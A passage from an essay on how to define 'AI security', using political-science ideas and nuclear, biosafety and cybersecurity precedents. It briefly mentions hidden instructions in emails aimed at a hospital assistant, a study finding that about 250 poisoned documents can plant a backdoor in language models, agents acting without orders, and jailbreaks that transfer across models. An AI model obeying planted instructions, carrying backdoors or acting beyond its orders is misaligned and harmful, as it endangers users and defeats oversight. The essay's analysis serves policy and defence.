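Precautions can also be standardised without agreement on the term "AI security", because an inspector can check a developer's encryption without knowing whether anyone calls it that. Gekker and colleagues want security standards that specify things an inspector can measure, such as encryption or how quickly a monitor detects an intrusion, instead of telling developers to "adequately protect" their weights.

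### A definition with blanks to fill in

Another option is to agree on what a definition must specify, and let each group fill in the details. In 1952 the political scientist Arnold Wolfers warned that people who talk about "national security" without specifying what they mean create more confusion than politics or scholarship can afford. Baldwin developed his point into seven questions. Here is how three people who say they work on AI security might answer them:

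| Question | Hospital tester | Man at the model developer | National-security official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security for whom? | Patients | The developer | The country |
| For which values? | Privacy of their records | Sole possession of the weights | Independence, and a lead over rivals |
| How much? | Leaks rare enough for the hospitals to accept | Enough to stop all but the most capable spies | Enough that a rival gains nothing by attacking |
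| From what threats? | Anyone who can send an email | A foreign intelligence service | A rival state |
| By what means? | Limits on what the assistant can open and send | Offline machines, few people with access | Sanctions, spying, control of chip exports |
| At what cost? | Slower replies | Slower research | Lost trade, worse relations |
| Over what period? | As long as the assistant is in use | Until the model is out of date | Decades |

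Filling in the table removes several arguments. The tester and the man at the developer, for example, no longer need to argue about offline machines, because neither has reason to object to the other's column. Harriet Farlow's complaint about model weights is partly about the top row, because she thinks the developer has replaced the system as the thing to protect. Writing down "for whom" won't bring money back to the systems she cares about, but it would show readers which kind of work a grant or conference is for.

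Other disagreements remain even when both sides fill in the table perfectly, because they can still want opposite things. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. It spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept secret for its own spying until someone stole the agency's tools and published them. An official who finds a similar flaw in popular AI agent software has the same choice. Keeping it secret may help the country watch a rival, while reporting it would let hospitals fix their AI assistants.

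A shared definition also leaves open how much security is enough. Responding to the American general Jacob Devers, who held that a country that is only half secure isn't secure at all, Baldwin argues that complete security is unattainable, so people always have to decide how much they want and what they would give up for it. For example, a developer with ten spare engineers can assign them to work on hidden instructions or on guarding the weights. The definition doesn't settle that choice, but the bottom rows of the table make it harder to ignore what the developer would give up.

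The time period matters for a similar reason. In Baldwin's example, a high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun may protect you from your neighbours for now, but making friends with them may be better in the long run. An official who restricts chip exports to keep a lead this year may give a rival a reason to build its own chips.

For most purposes, Baldwin asks for answers to only the first four of the seven questions, adding the other three when people compare policies. A supplier could meet the shorter requirement in one sentence: "We tested whether someone who can only send email could make the assistant reveal patients' records, and fewer than one hostile email in 10,000 succeeded." The hospitals would learn much more from this than from a certificate of AI security.

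People may prefer to leave "AI security" vague. Baldwin reports Barry Buzan's suggestion that policymakers find the ambiguity of "national security" useful. A minister who promises "AI security" can please both voters who worry about fraud and voters who worry about China. A company can sell "AI security" to customers who each imagine it covers their own problem. People are therefore most likely to define the term when somebody can insist on it, as a hospital can by refusing to buy an assistant until the supplier explains what it means by "AI security".

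### Agreeing on what to do

Judges often have to decide a case together even though they disagree about what justice is. According to *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995), they do this by agreeing on the result and a fairly narrow reason for it, without settling the deeper principles. If they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

For example, two judges might agree that a landlord gave a tenant too little notice, even though one believes courts should enforce contracts strictly and the other believes they should protect the weaker party. They can rule on the ground that the lease required 60 days' notice and the landlord gave 30, so the tenant doesn't have to wait for them to settle their broader disagreement.

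The hospitals could settle the rules for their email assistant in this way. They might propose that a staff member must approve every message containing a patient's records. The tester supports the rule because of hidden instructions, a researcher who studies how to contain agents because the model might misbehave on its own, and the hospitals' lawyer because of privacy law. The hospitals can adopt the rule without deciding whether it counts as safety or security.

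A year later, a supplier offers a filter that catches nearly every hidden instruction, and the finance director asks whether staff can stop approving messages. The tester may now say yes. The containment researcher says no, because the filter looks for attacks from outside and does nothing about the model itself. The lawyer wants to know whether the law still requires a human check. They had agreed on the rule but not on when it should end, so they disagree again. They could have reduced this problem by writing each person's reason next to the rule, even without reconciling them.

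Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech. Constitution writers need formulas because they would never finish if they had to settle every case first. But a formula can also hide that nobody has agreed to do anything. The hospital tester, the developer's employee and the official could all readily sign "Developers should make AI secure." One way to tell whether a text commits its signers to particular practices is to ask whether two inspectors who read it separately would check the same things.

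The OECD blog post *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, which gives its authors' views and not the organisation's, focuses mostly on practical steps. It describes AI security as building on cybersecurity and going beyond it, then suggests that countries could together share benchmarks and testing environments, set up better channels for reporting weaknesses, agree on reference points for secure design, and have governments talk regularly with companies. Both an official who thinks mainly about national power and the hospital tester could support all four steps.

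One study the OECD's post cites is a good example of such cooperation. In 2025 the company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found that as few as 250 malicious documents could be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) in models of very different sizes. They could measure this together because they agreed on what to count.

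Agreeing on measures is most attractive when a problem is urgent and the deeper argument shows no sign of ending. If the problem isn't urgent, people may do better to keep arguing, since they might find a better measure than the one they would have settled for. Agreeing on measures also works only when there is a measure that everyone wants, and there is none for the hospitals and the official who wants to keep a software flaw secret.

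### One word that each group uses in its own way

The field could also leave "AI security" without a shared definition. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) argue that people don't need consensus to cooperate, in science or other work. Their example is the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, founded in 1908 by Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a shipping and sugar fortune. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to study how environments shape the evolution of species. He depended on university administrators, amateur collectors, hired hands and Alexander's money, and most of these people didn't need to share his interest in evolutionary theory.

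The groups shared things such as specimens, species and the terrain of California, which Star and Griesemer call "boundary objects". A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. It is loosely structured when the groups use it together and more tightly structured when one group uses it alone. An amateur could bring in a bird because she loved birds, and Grinnell could use the same bird as evidence about evolution.

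Conferences already use "AI security" as a broad label to some extent. It attracts both people who guard model weights and people who study prompt injection, and a stricter title might have kept half of them away. Organisers can then give each group its own session with a more exact name.

The museum relied on standard methods as well as flexible objects. Grinnell wrote detailed rules for collecting and preserving specimens, and Star and Griesemer give these methods as one of two main reasons for the museum's success. They say that letting everyone do as they liked would not have been enough. Star later complained in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010) that many users of the idea of boundary objects had concentrated on flexibility and neglected the rest of the model. She added that boundary objects aren't useful at every scale.

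The label "AI security" is flexible, but its ambiguity is hard to defend as productive because the groups that use it have few shared rules for recording anything. A standard form for reporting incidents would be a better candidate for a boundary object, and standard forms are one of the four types that Star and Griesemer describe. The form could record which system was involved, what happened, what access the person or program responsible had, who was harmed, and how the harm came to light. A tester at a hospital could search the completed forms for hidden instructions, an employee of an AI developer for stolen files, and a containment researcher for agents that acted without orders. They could all use the same forms without accepting each other's names for an incident.

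Whoever designs the form has some power over everyone else. According to doc.surf's *boundary object*, the information scientist Isto Huvila used the case of archaeological reports to argue that creating a boundary object always involves some dominance of one group over others. If developers designed the incident form, it might have twelve questions about stolen model weights and only a box marked "other" for leaked patient records. Groups that were absent when the form was written would then barely appear in the resulting statistics.

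### Nuclear power

The history of other fields with similar terms gives some idea of how long agreement takes. In the nuclear industry, safety broadly means preventing accidents and security means stopping malicious people. Qi and colleagues note that governments handled the two separately in negotiations and treaties, so the laws and information-sharing practices for each developed differently.

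The first major treaty on protecting nuclear material from theft, agreed in 1979, set levels of protection for stated amounts of material without depending on a general definition of security. The strictest level applied to two kilograms or more of plutonium. Governments adopted a separate convention on the safety of nuclear power stations in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident. In 2005 they agreed to extend the 1979 treaty to protect nuclear facilities against sabotage, but so many were slow to ratify the change that it took effect only in 2016.

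The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has working definitions of safety and security, but notes in its safety glossary that there is no exact distinction between them in general. In 2023, according to Qi and colleagues, the agency was still suggesting that the two communities would benefit from working together more. After more than 40 years, the nuclear industry has detailed duties for both safety and security, but the boundary between them is still slightly vague.

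One practical conflict between safety and security is over when to share information. After an accident, safety engineers want every other power station to learn what went wrong, but security staff may want to keep a weakness quiet until every station has fixed it. The editors of an AI incident database would face the same choice whenever a report described an attack that still worked, and a better definition of "AI security" wouldn't settle when to publish.

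The nuclear case gives reason to hope for agreement on measures, but plutonium can be weighed, and nobody has an equally good way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. A treaty that set levels of protection for models would need a substitute for the two-kilogram threshold.

### Biology

Laboratories that handle germs have come closer to a fixed definition. The World Health Organization first published its laboratory biosafety manual in 1983. The third edition added "biosecurity" in 2004, three years after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists. Biosafety meant preventing unintentional exposure to germs and their accidental release, while biosecurity meant preventing their loss, theft, misuse or intentional release.

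The WHO's definition of biosecurity is close to the line that Lin and colleagues draw for AI, except that it also covers the loss of samples, which can be accidental. Including loss is practical because the same locks and inventories prevent both loss and theft. This suggests that a definition can be useful without following one principle consistently.

The definitions settled what "biosafety" and "biosecurity" mean in laboratories, but hardly anywhere else. New Zealand's Biosecurity Act of 1993 aims to keep out pests and diseases that threaten farms and wildlife. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, an international agreement from 2000, deals with genetically modified organisms. Farmers, customs officers and laboratory managers still use the two words for different jobs. This causes few problems because customs officers looking for fruit flies rarely have to write rules with people guarding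 anthrax.

Laboratory managers have to handle both biosafety and biosecurity, which sometimes conflict. A sign on the door that names the germ inside protects a cleaner or a firefighter, but it also helps a thief. In 2019 ISO published a standard for managing "biorisk", which covers both, so that one manager could weigh the sign's benefits against its dangers. The new term didn't replace the older ones, but it gave managers a name for their combined responsibilities.

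AI developers could copy this arrangement more easily than the field as a whole. A company can make one manager responsible for hidden instructions, stolen weights and disobedient agents, under any job title it chooses. Laboratories around the world also already used the WHO's manual, an advantage that nobody in AI security has.

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the closest precedent, though the least orderly one. In 2008 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, defined it with a long list of tools, policies, safeguards, training and other measures for protecting the "cyber environment" and its users. In 2015 the EU's cybersecurity agency concluded that no single definition could cover everything people meant by the word, and recommended choosing one to suit the context. The EU nevertheless put a definition into law in 2019, covering the activities needed to protect networks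 and information systems, their users and other people affected by cyber threats.

By then people had been fighting computer crime together for decades. The Budapest Convention of 2001, the first international treaty on the subject, lists acts that members must make illegal, such as breaking into a computer or interfering with its data, but doesn't define "cybercrime". Police in two countries could therefore cooperate on a break-in 18 years before EU law defined cybersecurity.

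Governments with different political systems have disagreed even about what to call cybersecurity. Russia first brought a resolution on the subject to the United Nations in 1998. Russia and China have generally preferred the term "information security", which can include protecting a state from information it considers harmful, while the United States and its allies have wanted the subject to exclude the content of speech. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including Russia, China and the United States, nevertheless agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including one that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure by digital means. The experts did not settle the argument about content, and governments have since accused one another of breaking the norms.

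This is roughly what Sunstein's account predicts. Governments could reach the agreement because it was specific, but it was weak because those that disagreed about the purpose had little reason to enforce it against themselves.

The field also has a public list of known software flaws, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, that works much like Grinnell's specimens. Since 1999 it has given each flaw on it a number. Before that, two security products might use different names for the same flaw, and a customer couldn't easily tell whether the products had found one problem or two. Now a researcher can cite the number in a paper, a software company can put it in a repair notice, and a hospital can use it to check whether it has installed the repair. They don't need to agree on how serious the flaw is or what cybersecurity means.

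AI flaws are harder to number. A typical entry on the list identifies a product and the affected versions, so users know when an update has removed the flaw. But a wording that jailbreaks one model may also work on five others from different companies, and stop working on two of them after the next round of training. The OECD's post notes that AI weaknesses often don't fit existing procedures for disclosing flaws. Somebody would have to decide whether six models with the same weakness have one flaw or six, and how similar two jailbreaks must be to share a number. Those are also arguments about definitions, but a small group of people who handle such reports every day could try an answer and change it if it didn't work.
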